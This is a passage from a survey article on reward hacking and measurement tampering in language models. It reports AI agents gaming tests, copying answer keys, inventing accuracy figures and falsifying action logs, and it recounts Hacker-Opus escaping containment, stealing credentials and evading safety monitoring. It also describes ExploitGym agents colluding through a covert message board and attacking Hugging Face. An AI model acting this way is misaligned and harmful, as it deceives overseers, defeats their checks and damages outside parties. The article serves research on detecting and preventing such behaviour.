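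Another difficulty is that language models may have been trained on descriptions of the grids, which have been public since 2017. The 2026 researchers left goals and rules out of their prompts partly for this reason, but doing so also made the results harder to interpret. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) uses five of the grids, but not the tomato one, and likewise leaves safety goals out of the descriptions. It also recasts the same problems as office and software tasks, such as moving a database or reviewing documents for compliance, which are closer to the work language models do.

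## Experiments with language models

A language model's sensor is the grader that turns its work into a number. For code, this is usually a test suite, which runs the program on a set of inputs and compares the results with the right answers. The state is whether the program works, and the sensor reading is the number of tests it passes. For a conversation or an essay, the grader may be a reward model (a network trained to predict which answers people prefer) or a second language model that scores the answer.

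Suppose a test suite checks a sorting program on five lists. A model could write a program that just returns five stored answers, which would pass every test but couldn't sort any other list. This is reward hacking without tampering, because the tests run properly but cover too little. If the model instead rewrote the tests so that any program passes, it would be tampering with the reward process. The cleaning robot needs three hours to cover its lens, but a coding model can often reach its sensor, the tests, in one step because they are in the folder where it works. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, notes that SWE-bench, a well-known set of programming tasks, has this layout.

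### Detecting tampered measurements

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, turned the SmartVault diamond problem into a test for language models. In one of their four datasets, the vault is a list in a short computer program and the diamond is an item on the list. A "protector" and a "robber" each run some commands. Three checks then report how shiny the shiniest item is, how hard the hardest item is, and whether the vault's printed description mentions a diamond. In some programs the diamond is gone but all three checks are still positive, because the commands have left decoys or altered what a check returns. Roger and colleagues call these cases fake positives.

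They start with a model trained to predict the checks' results and try to turn it into a detector of the diamond itself. They have a trusted set of programs, which use only simple commands and never fool the checks, and an untrusted set, in which some programs fool them. They don't give the detector the true answers for the untrusted set. Its score is the probability that it ranks a random real positive above a random fake one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

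Training on the trusted set alone has the same problem as the vault's two reporters, because "the diamond is there" and "all the checks are positive" fit that set equally well. One of the better methods uses disagreement between checks instead. If one check finds a diamond and another doesn't, something has probably interfered with a check. The researchers train a small classifier to recognize such cases from the model's internal activity, then apply it to cases where all the checks agree. The original vault argument leaves out this use for extra sensors. Even if one plan can fool every camera, plans that fool only some of them provide examples of tampering.

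The disagreement method did best on a dataset of stories about an AI that has to reach a profit target and sometimes plans to deceive the auditor, though it was far from perfect. On the diamond programs, four methods beat the simple approaches, but the paper gives conflicting accounts of how close they came to a detector trained on the true answers. On the most realistic dataset, where the task was to tell whether a function that passed all its tests was correct, the simple approaches did better than the new ones. That dataset has no failed tampering attempts that leave strong evidence, and the model had trouble predicting even the test results.

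Roger and colleagues made the fake positives themselves instead of training an AI to produce them, so the results don't show how well a detector would work against a system that was learning to evade it. The detector in REALab failed against such a system.

More recent benchmarks mostly let agents work and then check what they did for cheating. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems in a setting where cheating was easy, and compared three ways to detect it: a language model acting as a judge, extra tests hidden from the agent, and a check for edited test files. The judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and the hidden tests added very little. Two commercial coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, openly cheated on some problems.

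A judge may need to see more than the finished program to detect reward hacking. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and uses two language models to judge the results. In one task, the judges agreed on 41 cases of reward hacking. In all 41, the evidence was in the record of the agent's actions, and none was directly visible in the code it submitted. Scoring the whole record has the same advantage here as in the example of the room with the rug.

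### Thirteen models and a choice of shortcuts

Thaman's benchmark measures how often models take a shortcut when an honest solution is available. The tasks resemble ordinary technical work, such as cleaning data, searching logs, speeding up a program and reconstructing missing records. The prompt doesn't mention cheating or monitoring. A grader outside the model's reach recomputes the right answer. A separate set of rules is used to check the log of the model's actions for exploits, so a run can be correct and still count as an exploit.

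In one run, OpenAI's o3 had to find certain entries in a 50-megabyte log file. The intended solution takes about eight commands, but the model found a grader file containing the answers and copied them in two. In another run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a predictive model. It determined that the submission checker never opened the trained model, so it submitted an empty file and invented accuracy figures.

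Each task has a standard and a hard version. Both allow the same shortcuts, but the hard version takes more work to complete honestly because it has larger files, decoys and tighter limits.

| Model | Task success (%) | Runs with exploits, standard (%) | Runs with exploits, hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 82.0 | 0.6 | 3.4 |
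| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8 | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.1 | 0.8 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4o | 79.5 | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0 | 3.9 | 8.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2 | 4.6 | 9.7 |
| o1 | 86.7 | 6.8 | 12.4 |
| o3-mini | 82.6 | 7.1 | 13.8 |
| o4-mini | 84.8 | 8.4 | 15.2 |
| o3 | 87.9 | 11.8 | 19.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2 | 13.9 | 22.3 |

Ability alone doesn't explain these exploit rates. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest success rate and no exploits on the standard tasks, while o3 succeeded almost as often and cheated in more than a tenth of its runs. Training seems to matter more. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero were trained from the same base model, but V3 then learned mainly by imitating examples and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. Their exploit rates were 0.6% and 13.9%, and the gap was similar in all four kinds of task. The models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google show the same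 pattern, with more exploits where reinforcement learning played a larger part. Thaman notes that the comparison between the DeepSeek models doesn't isolate reinforcement learning, because all of their training after the base model differed.

Thaman also links tasks into chains of up to seven, where each task needs the previous one's output. Exploits were rare in chains of one or two tasks, rose moderately up to four, jumped at five and then levelled off. Thaman attributes the jump to the grader's use of hidden data, which starts at the fifth step in every kind of task and prevents the model from checking its own work. The design therefore doesn't support reading the pattern as an effect of a longer horizon. A longer job also doesn't mean that the agent counts rewards further into the future.

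All 13 models cheated more often on the hard versions of the tasks, where a successful honest run took a median of 23 commands, compared with 12 on the standard versions. For the two Claude models that never cheated on the standard tasks, the increase is too small to be statistically reliable by itself, but the pattern across all 13 models is very unlikely to be chance. Thaman concludes that models turn to exploits when these become much simpler than the honest solution. The absence of cheating on easy tasks is therefore weak evidence that a model won't cheat on difficult ones.

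Among models that show their reasoning, 72% of exploit runs included an explicit justification, usually about saving time. The model that invented its accuracy figures wrote that it was prioritizing a valid submission. These examples show little sign of a plan against the people who set the task. But the other 28% of runs included no explicit justification, and a model's written reasoning can leave out what produced its answer.

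Exploit rates from different benchmarks are hard to compare. Thaman counts merely reading the grader's file as an exploit, whereas *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) doesn't count a model that reads the tests without changing or copying from them. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tries to avoid such judgments by building shortcuts into text games so that a program can verify whether an agent used them. Thaman's 13 models date from 2024 and 2025, and their rates shouldn't be applied to the models that have replaced them.

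### Customer ratings and sales quotas

Tests and log files are a narrow set of sensors. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, by Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, uses eight settings, five of which involve no programming.

The customer service setting is close to the corridor experiment that the gridworlds lack. The model helps customers of a software company and is instructed to end each conversation with a link to rate its performance. One customer is friendly and the other is belligerent. The rating is an over-broad reading because it depends on the customer's temper as well as the service. The model can't do much about the customer's temper, but it controls who gets the link. The researchers measure how much more often it omits the link for the belligerent customer than for the friendly one.

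In another setting, the model sorts a user's email into messages to read and messages to ignore. In one message, a colleague suggests replacing the email assistant with a better one. The researchers compare how often the model hides this message with how often it hides a similar one about a different program's assistant. In a sales setting, the model has a quota that it can meet only by recording an invalid sale. In a data-entry setting, one of the files the model must summarize is empty, and the program that reviews the work checks only the format.

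All the leading models the researchers tested gamed at least some of the time in most of the eight settings. Grok 4 had the highest average rate of gaming, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 had the lowest.

To examine the role of training, the researchers compared four pairs of openly available models. The second model in each pair was the first after further training that included reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. In every pair, the second model gamed more often than the first, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The smallest increase was in a pair whose first model had already learned to imitate the reasoning of other models.

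The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Since mathematics and programming made up much of the training, the 43% suggests that gaming spreads to quite different tasks, though much less strongly. Other explanations are possible, because some of the models also trained on a broader range of tasks with reward models, and some of the earlier models weren't capable enough to cheat in the more complicated settings. The researchers can't tell how much of the gaming comes from exploits that training rewarded and how much from the style of reasoning that training produced.

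Increasing a model's reasoning effort had a small effect on gaming. All six models gamed more overall at high effort than at low effort, but the error bars overlapped for three of them, and each model gamed less at high effort in at least one setting.

### Does the model follow its grader?

A high rate of exploits doesn't establish that a model is pursuing its score. A model may skip difficult tests because doing so was once rewarded, without any reasoning about graders. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a joint study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, calls a model reward-seeking if it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. In one example from late in training, a model answered 4 when a user asked for a random odd number and stray text in the prompt suggested that a grader would reward even ones.

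Simply telling a model what its grader likes is a poor test, because models can be suspicious of what appears in a prompt. The researchers instead change the model's beliefs by training it on invented articles, papers and textbook passages. Python, a programming language, has two common ways to build a list, called loops and comprehensions. One copy of the model reads documents in which graders prefer comprehensions and some other authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers loops. A second copy reads the reverse. The measure is

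grader gap = share of comprehensions in the first copy − share in the second

Suppose, for illustration, that the first copy uses comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%. The gap is then 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that follows the user instead has a negative gap, and one that ignores both has a gap near zero. The grader's and user's preferences have to conflict because a model that only learned that graders like comprehensions might start using them for the user's sake. During ordinary training the grader and the user mostly want the same thing, much as the apricot and the button coincide, so the researchers had to create cases where they differ.

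They applied this to several stages of a reinforcement learning run for o3 that was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow over the run. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, the gap stayed small and changed less, so the model hadn't just become generally more obedient.

The model's honesty followed the same pattern. In one evaluation, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a restricted tool, and then can't finish the task without it. In another, it faces negative consequences unless it falsifies a report. At the early stage, the model's honesty depended little on whether it believed that graders reward honesty or task completion, but at the late stage it depended on this a great deal.

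The researchers tested the measure on models whose habits they knew. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to reward hack, and the gap for comprehensions was 86 points in that model and 33 in the original. The gap changed much less in a second model, Kimi K2.5, which according to Redwood had also learned to hack less strongly. The researchers also trained three models to flatter the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership, and on short programming tasks the measure correctly identified the authority each time.

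This is better evidence of reward-seeking than any rate of exploits, because the only thing that varies is what the model believes about its grader. It also weakens Turner's objection that trained models don't pursue reward, although none of these tests lets the model interfere with the reward signal, which Turner's own criterion requires. The main result comes from one training run, and developers don't release models at that stage. In the comments on *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a reader noticed that the released o3 scored lower than two versions from its training, and suggested that later safety training had removed, or at least masked, the drive towards reward.

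### From cheating to attacks

Researchers have studied whether a model that learns to cheat also becomes willing to do serious damage. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* cites *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), a study of reward tampering by Carson Denison and colleagues, as one of the works showing that rewarding certain hacks can lead to more nefarious behaviour. Thaman describes a 2025 study by Taylor and colleagues in which training on a large set of harmless hacks led models to hack in new settings and sometimes to behave harmfully in unrelated ones.

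In November 2025, Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* studied models that learned to cheat in coding environments Anthropic uses for real training. In some evaluations, these models then pretended to be aligned or did things that resembled sabotage. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind of misbehaviour produces other kinds.

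Nobody outside Anthropic could check this directly, so Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment with open models at the UK AI Security Institute (*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, 2026). They used two models from the Olmo 3 family and two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family, with programming problems that allowed three kinds of cheating. The models learned about these cheats either from the prompt or from about 70,000 invented documents they were trained on before the reinforcement learning.

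When the prompt described the reward hacks, all four models learned to use them under most training settings. With only the documents, both Olmo models learned to hack, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

The wider misbehaviour varied across evaluations. After training with the prompt, the models with the most serious misbehaviour had overall misalignment scores of about 4% to 6%. After training with the documents, the models that hacked scored between 5.7% and 12.8%. The highest score came mostly from one evaluation, Frame Colleague, where the model misbehaved 65% of the time, compared with about 2.5% to 5.5% in the other three evaluations reported. The researchers also ran the same training with the hacks disabled. The larger Olmo model scored clearly higher with the hacks enabled, but the difference was less clear for the smaller one, because it also drifted slightly towards misalignment with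 the hacks disabled.

Golechha and colleagues also found that the invented documents raised the misalignment score in two of the four models before any reinforcement learning, an effect Anthropic had not seen. They used a stricter judge because the original judges sometimes counted gibberish or philosophical discussion as misalignment.

By contrast, *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* used reinforcement learning to train Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b to reward hack and found no emergent misalignment. The paper describes this as possibly consistent with the UK result, where the rates were low and varied a lot between runs. Redwood's reward hackers started from the same two models, so a model may plausibly come to follow its grader closely without becoming malicious in general.

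Golechha and colleagues suspect that three kinds of cheating were too few. A model can memorize three tricks, but a larger variety might force it to learn something more general. They also wonder whether smaller open models associate cheating less strongly with being bad. A model can generalize from "I am a model doing bad things" to "I am a bad model" only if it regards its conduct as both wrong and its own.

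### Hacker-Opus

The largest of these experiments was also far more varied. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Anthropic's Opus on 80 production environments that they knew were open to cheating. They call the model Hacker-Opus and consider it a plausible stand-in for what a real training run might produce if Anthropic hadn't worked to prevent and detect reward hacking.

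In simulated cybersecurity evaluations, Hacker-Opus broke out of the environment meant to contain it, stole credentials, and attacked other organizations' systems to get an answer key. Some of the simulations were modelled on real events, including the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. In one, the model was told that the internet access was real and that nothing outside the evaluation was a permitted target, but it attacked an outside system even after describing that system as real. In another, it carried out an attack despite finding notes from an earlier agent that had considered one and stopped for ethical reasons.

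Hacker-Opus also misbehaved outside computer security. It was willing to tamper with its own reward function, gave advice on making biological weapons to satisfy a grader, and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring so it could cheat on a task. Its written reasoning during these actions showed a strong desire to satisfy the grader or get a high score.

The model the researchers started with never carried out an unauthorized attack. They tentatively conclude that reward hacking in training plausibly contributed to the recent real incidents. Comparing the model before and after training can't fully separate the effect of rewarded cheating from the effect of so much reinforcement learning. The UK researchers' runs with the hacks disabled help separate the two, although their models are much smaller.

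In evaluations without a clear grader, or without a misaligned option that would earn a high reward, Hacker-Opus appeared aligned. The researchers found no evidence of self-preservation or of sabotaging research. Its misbehaviour spread differently from that in Anthropic's 2025 paper, where models misbehaved in evaluations unrelated to the coding tasks. Hacker-Opus pursued the score in new tasks and did great harm in the process, but its behaviour gave no sign of a general wish to cause harm.

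The two results come from different models, environments and evaluations, so they don't contradict each other. Hacker-Opus fits half of the UK researchers' guess about variety, since it learned from 80 environments and its pursuit of the score generalized.

Good behaviour without a grader may not show that a model is aligned. One of the researchers comments that it is very hard to tell from ordinary alignment tests that Hacker-Opus is misaligned at all. Whether a setting counts as having no grader also depends on what the model believes. Højmark and colleagues point out that a reward-seeking model may behave well in an alignment evaluation because it infers that the evaluation rewards good behaviour. There is a small hint of this in the UK experiments, where telling a misaligned Olmo model that it was in an evaluation reduced its misbehaviour more than telling it to act ethically. Golechha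 and colleagues tested only two models in this way and aren't confident in the effect.

### Reward in later episodes

Cohen's argument about securing the camera applies only to an agent that values rewards far into the future. Qi and colleagues looked for signs that Hacker-Opus cared about reward beyond the current episode (the single task it is working on) and found none. The other experiments in this section don't test this directly. Højmark and colleagues' measure doesn't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to avoid modification or gain influence later.

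Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* warns that training could produce goals other than reward in the current episode. A model might pursue reinforcement for each action, or it might want companies to deploy it, whatever reward it receives. A model that wanted deployment could have reason to behave well in one episode for the sake of many later ones. The essay is explicitly speculation about the future.

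Hacker-Opus attacked outside systems even though its horizon was only one episode, because it could reach them during the episode and they held something that would raise its score. Boxed Myopic AI also counts only the current episode's reward, and its designers rely on a sealed room to prevent such attacks.

### Changes that reduced the behaviour

Changing the model's environment reduced exploits the most. Thaman compared the usual set-up with a hardened one that protected the grader's files, limited what the model could read, verified each step and randomized intermediate results. Across all models and tasks, the exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success fell only from 83.2% to 82.8%. Stricter boundaries around the evaluation cut exploits by 41.5% when used alone, and limiting file access cut them by 36.9%. In the causal diagrams, hardening deletes paths from the model's actions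 to the reading. It doesn't change how readily a model uses any path that remains, and Thaman expects it to help less as models find subtler exploits.

Instructions can also reduce gaming, but the effect varies by model and setting. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models what they could do instead of gaming an impossible task, such as skipping the item with the empty file. In the data-entry setting, this brought gaming below 3% for every model except Grok, whose rate fell to 7%. The instructions worked less well in the programming settings, where one test required a wrong answer. Averaged over the impossible tasks, they greatly reduced gaming by the OpenAI and xAI models but left the other models' rates unchanged or slightly higher.

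Instructing models not to use the specific exploit in each setting reduced gaming for every model except Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which gamed little to begin with. Gaming dropped nearly to zero in the sales setting and, again, by less in the programming settings. This would be harder in practice, since designers rarely know in advance which exploits to forbid. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds that agents sometimes ignore such instructions even while referring to them in their reasoning.

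Reinforcement learning can also override an instruction. In the UK experiments where the prompt described the hacks, it also included an instruction not to use them. The models learned to use them anyway because the hacks brought reward.

Hu, Wright and colleagues report preliminary results in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* showing that training a model on documents that discussed Claude's tendency to reward hack, without demonstrating it, could either increase or decrease reward hacking.

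Another approach is to accept that some cheating will still occur and try to limit what the model learns from it. In inoculation prompting, researchers tell the model during training that hacking is acceptable, in the hope that learning to hack won't also teach it that it is a bad model. The UK researchers got less clear results with this method than Anthropic's 2025 paper reported. They trained the smaller Olmo model with six versions of the prompt, and it learned to hack under all of them, soonest when told to hack. On two of the evaluations, misalignment was highest with inoculation prompts, although the method is meant to reduce it. The test doesn't settle whether the method works, because the researchers used a training setting that they later found tends to reduce emergent misalignment.

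That setting penalised models for moving too far from the original model's behaviour. With a larger penalty, models still learned to hack, but their written reasoning more often looked like an honest attempt to solve the problem. The evidence comes from a handful of runs. If it holds up, a common training technique could make cheating harder to detect by reading a model's reasoning.

Punishing misbehaviour directly has a similar weakness. Højmark and colleagues warn that it may change only what the model believes its grader rewards, because an aligned model and a reward-seeking one can behave identically while a grader is watching. They recommend testing for reward-seeking at intermediate stages of training as well as after release.

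## Cases from robots, training runs and evaluations

In most of these experiments, the researchers knew in advance how a model could cheat. Engineers have also found reward hacking by accident while trying to build a working robot or a fair test.

### Three robots and their measurements

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) reports a collection of around 60 such cases. In one, a robot arm had to stack a red Lego block on top of a blue one. Its reward was the height of the red block's underside when the arm wasn't touching the block. The arm turned the red block over, so its underside faced up and counted as high.

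The case comes from a 2017 paper on dexterous manipulation by Popov and colleagues. The problem is a badly chosen measure, not tampering or a reading that covers too much of the world, since the height of one face of the red block gives no information about the blue block. Krakovna and colleagues note that a fuller reward would also require the red block to be the right way up, with its underside lined up with the top of the blue one.

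A simulated robotic hand is harder to classify. In a 2017 paper on learning from human preferences by Paul Christiano and others, the hand was trained to grasp an object using the judgements of people who watched it on video. It learned instead to hover between the camera and the object, so that it only seemed to be holding the object. The reading in this case is a person's judgement of a two-dimensional image.

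This case seems closer to the dirt under the rug than to input tampering, even though the hand is roughly where the cleaning robot would put its photograph. If somebody had rolled the object away, the video would presumably have shown it leaving, which suggests that the picture still depended on what happened in the world. The camera didn't record depth well enough for people to tell a hand around the object from a hand in front of it. A second camera at the side would have shown the gap between the hand and the object.

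The third robot was physical, built from a Lego Mindstorms kit for a 2004 paper. Its designers rewarded it for staying on a marked path and let it go forward, left or right. They expected it to follow the path's turns, but it could zigzag slowly backwards by alternating two combinations of moves, so it travelled the straight stretch at the start over and over.

The robot correctly detected that it was on the path, but this reading did not measure progress along the path. The robot's sensors were too limited for the designers to base the reward on position alone, so they added a reward for moving forward instead. This was also a badly chosen measure, but the limits of the sensors partly forced the choice.

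### Cases from training

GenProg, a program that evolves repairs for faulty software, provides a much clearer case of tampering than the robots do. One test compared the repaired software's output with the correct output stored in a file. GenProg deleted the file, and the repair then passed.

Cases that resemble the corridor are rarer. MIRI describes a 2018 study by Zech and colleagues of models trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. The models learned to recognize scans from hospitals where pneumonia was more common, and did much worse on unfamiliar scans. The X-rays were accurate, but they carried information about the hospital as well as the lungs. The parallel is loose, because the X-rays were the models' input and not their reward. The models also only labeled scans, so they could exploit the information about the hospital but couldn't affect it, for example by moving patients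 between hospitals.

OpenAI used a reward model meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality in ChatGPT. According to MIRI, the model gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, which nobody had intended. OpenAI then used some of those answers to train new models, and several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins.

OpenAI found more serious cases when it reviewed its past training runs for an August 2026 technical report. One agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not read. It got into the place where the library was stored and copied the original into its answer. Another had to publish a post whose "updated" time showed noon on April 22, 2025, on a site that offered no way to set that time. It gave itself administrator rights on the machine and used them to change the time. Both agents received a reward, which made them more likely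 to do similar things again.

The time stamp is a borderline case because the instruction specified a particular reading and the agent produced it. OpenAI points out that users sometimes want an intelligent agent to find a hidden shortcut, which makes it difficult to separate acceptable shortcuts from unacceptable ones during training.

### Cheating on tests

The model's reasons may not matter to a tester. In November 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) said that it counts as cheating any solution that violates the evaluator's intent, even if the prompt didn't forbid it and the model had no way of knowing. Such solutions may stop the test from measuring the ability it was built to measure. They can also make a model that follows the spirit of the instructions look worse than one that doesn't.

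NIST reports that the evaluation company Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online. When Scale AI blocked access to Hugging Face, which hosts many benchmarks, the models' performance fell by about 15%. This drop measures how much the access helped the models, not how often they cheated, and some of that help may have been legitimate.

MIRI collects more direct counts from organizations including Anthropic; METR, which independently evaluates AI models; Cursor, which makes a coding tool; and Transluce, which examined records of people using coding agents for their own work.

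| Who counted | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| METR, February to March 2026 | Attempts by Claude Opus 4.6 at tasks in an early version of MirrorCode that included an attempt to reward hack | About 80% |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | Runs of BrowseComp in which Claude Opus 4.6 tried to recover the answer key | 18, of which 2 succeeded |
| Cursor, June 2026 | Successful solutions by Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro that an auditing model judged to be copied from a known solution | 63% |
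| Transluce, August 2026 | Coding sessions with severe cases of overstating success or weakening oversight | Nearly 2% |

These numbers are not a sound basis for ranking models or companies, because each was counted differently. METR counted attempts, including those that failed. Cursor's auditor reviewed 731 runs, but the 63% refers only to the successful ones and depends on how well the auditor could tell copied solutions from original ones. Anthropic reported a count of 18, which can't be converted to a rate without the number of runs. Transluce looked at ordinary work and counted only the worst cases.

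Instructions did little to reduce reward hacking in a test that METR reported in June 2025. A model reward hacked in 80% of attempts, both with the original prompt and when asked not to cheat. The rate was 70% when the model was asked not to reward hack, and also when it was told that the work would help researchers fight Alzheimer's disease. The rate was 95% when the model was asked to use only methods that the task's designer likely intended.

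It is unclear whether more capable models cheat more. MIRI cites Cursor's finding that they generally do, except for GPT models, and a benchmark of impossible tasks on which they generally do, except for Claude models. A third benchmark, SpecBench, found less reward hacking among more capable models. Cheating also makes capability harder to measure. METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often on METR's software tasks than any other public model it had tested with the same set-up, and didn't consider the results a robust measure of the model's capability.

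### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents taking an OpenAI test attacked another company's computers. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can break into software. Each task names a target program and a known flaw, and the agent has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. The instructions said an agent would fail if it got the flag any other way.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, with some of its usual safeguards switched off to find out what the models could do. It meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, but about 1,200 of them found a way to message each other through a shared system for installing software. About 700 of those then attacked Hugging Face between July 11 and 13.

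The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files and about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and reasoned. They estimate that about 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

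According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets for Hugging Face and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on July 19 and informed Hugging Face the next day.

Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets can't be broken into through the intended flaw. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.

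### A check that didn't exist

Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without breaking into anything. They could have passed by submitting it, but they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also read the record of each agent's actions to check how it had obtained the flag. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI had not turned on any such check.

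The agents therefore put enormous effort into fooling a scorer that they had partly imagined. Some tried to replace their targets with easier ones, while others tried to falsify the records or learn how the scorer worked. The agents attacked Hugging Face because they hoped to find clues about the scorer there, in records of other ExploitGym runs.

Wijk and colleagues had AI agents analyse the records of 100 agents that joined around the peak hour, to find out why they joined. Each of the 100 could have several reasons.

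| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, its code, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords and keys | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The analysis labeled each agent with one main reason, which was understanding or reaching the scorer for about 60% of agents and finding solutions or records for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check these labels carefully, and they think the two reasons were often hard to separate. Even so, they conclude that the agents attacked mainly to understand the scorer rather than to steal answers.

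If they are right, the incident shows how a score can give an agent reasons to act far outside a test. The corridor mattered to the cleaning robot because it was in the picture. Hugging Face mattered to the agents because it might hold information about what determined their score, although it was not itself part of what determined it. Agents sent to look for a connection between its systems and their targets found none. Some agents also hoped that Hugging Face hosted part of the scorer or the targets, which would have given them something to change as well as information.

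A causal diagram of the real test would have shown a short path from the submitted flag to the score, but not the agents' reason to attack. They believed the path was longer and ran through a reader of their records, so the real scorer's simplicity did not reduce that reason. Designers who want to predict what an agent will try to control therefore also need to know what it believes about its scorer.

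The records were themselves a kind of sensor, and some agents tampered with them. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 records in which the command shown was not the one that ran, or the output was fake. All the cases they found were small tests. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both statements can be true only if those logs differ from the records the investigators received.

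### Other explanations for the attack

OpenAI says the agents had a simpler motive, which was to find solutions online, and Hugging Face's own investigators thought so too. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently linked to ExploitGym or a similar benchmark. This fits a search for answers and a search for clues about the scorer equally well, since both would lead to the same datasets. Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical account as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

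Whichever of these motives was stronger, the runs were meant to measure the models, not train them, so if the agents were pursuing a score, they had probably picked up the habit earlier. OpenAI found that cheating rose over the training runs that contributed to the incident, and that agents increasingly probed systems they weren't supposed to use. The research model had also been in training while agents were using an earlier message board. It could have learned that searching its surroundings often leads to reward without learning anything about graders.

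The grading rule may have contributed. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, a Romanian retelling of a Fortune article, describes an analysis by Brad Knox of the University of Texas at Austin and two co-authors. They found that an agent got the same failing mark for admitting it couldn't solve a task as for being caught cheating. Suppose a pass scores 1, a fail scores 0, and a cheat has a 1% chance of going unnoticed. Cheating then scores 0.01 on average, while admitting failure scores 0. If getting caught scored −0.1, cheating would average about −0.09. Knox thinks the missing penalty was probably one of the causes.

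Other agents' behaviour is harder to explain by any individual score. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but would give the others information. Many of these volunteers believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway, because the flag already appeared in their records. One wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." If they were right, volunteering would not lower their scores, but it would not raise them either, so their scores gave them no reason to volunteer. Another agent, by contrast, cancelled a planned experiment minutes before submitting, because it judged the risk to its own task too high.

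OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool, and thinks this habit spread to the improvised message board. On the board, agents received assignments and saw others at work. Of the 533 agents that had been there for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in. Many recognized that the attack was outside their task, and a few held back for ethical reasons. One agent that continued reasoned that its task was impossible and that its peers were taking part in the attack.

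In a later evaluation, OpenAI found that models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. Agents that had longer to work were also more likely to join the message board. OpenAI first treated the incident mainly as a security problem. By September, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* described it as the work of models that resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

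According to the motive analysis, the agents acted to get a passing mark, for themselves or for others, on tasks that would end within days. None of their reasons involved securing a reward far into the future, which Cohen argues a very advanced agent would do.

### Counting incidents and inferring motives

The rate of participation in the attack depends on which agents are counted. More than 90% of the agents already established on the message board took part, but the 700 attackers were only 3.5% of all agents if OpenAI launched 20,000, and less than 1% if it launched 90,000. The exact number is not public. The investigators' records came from searches for agents that had used the message board or shown signs of the intrusion, so they can't show what the other agents did when they got stuck.

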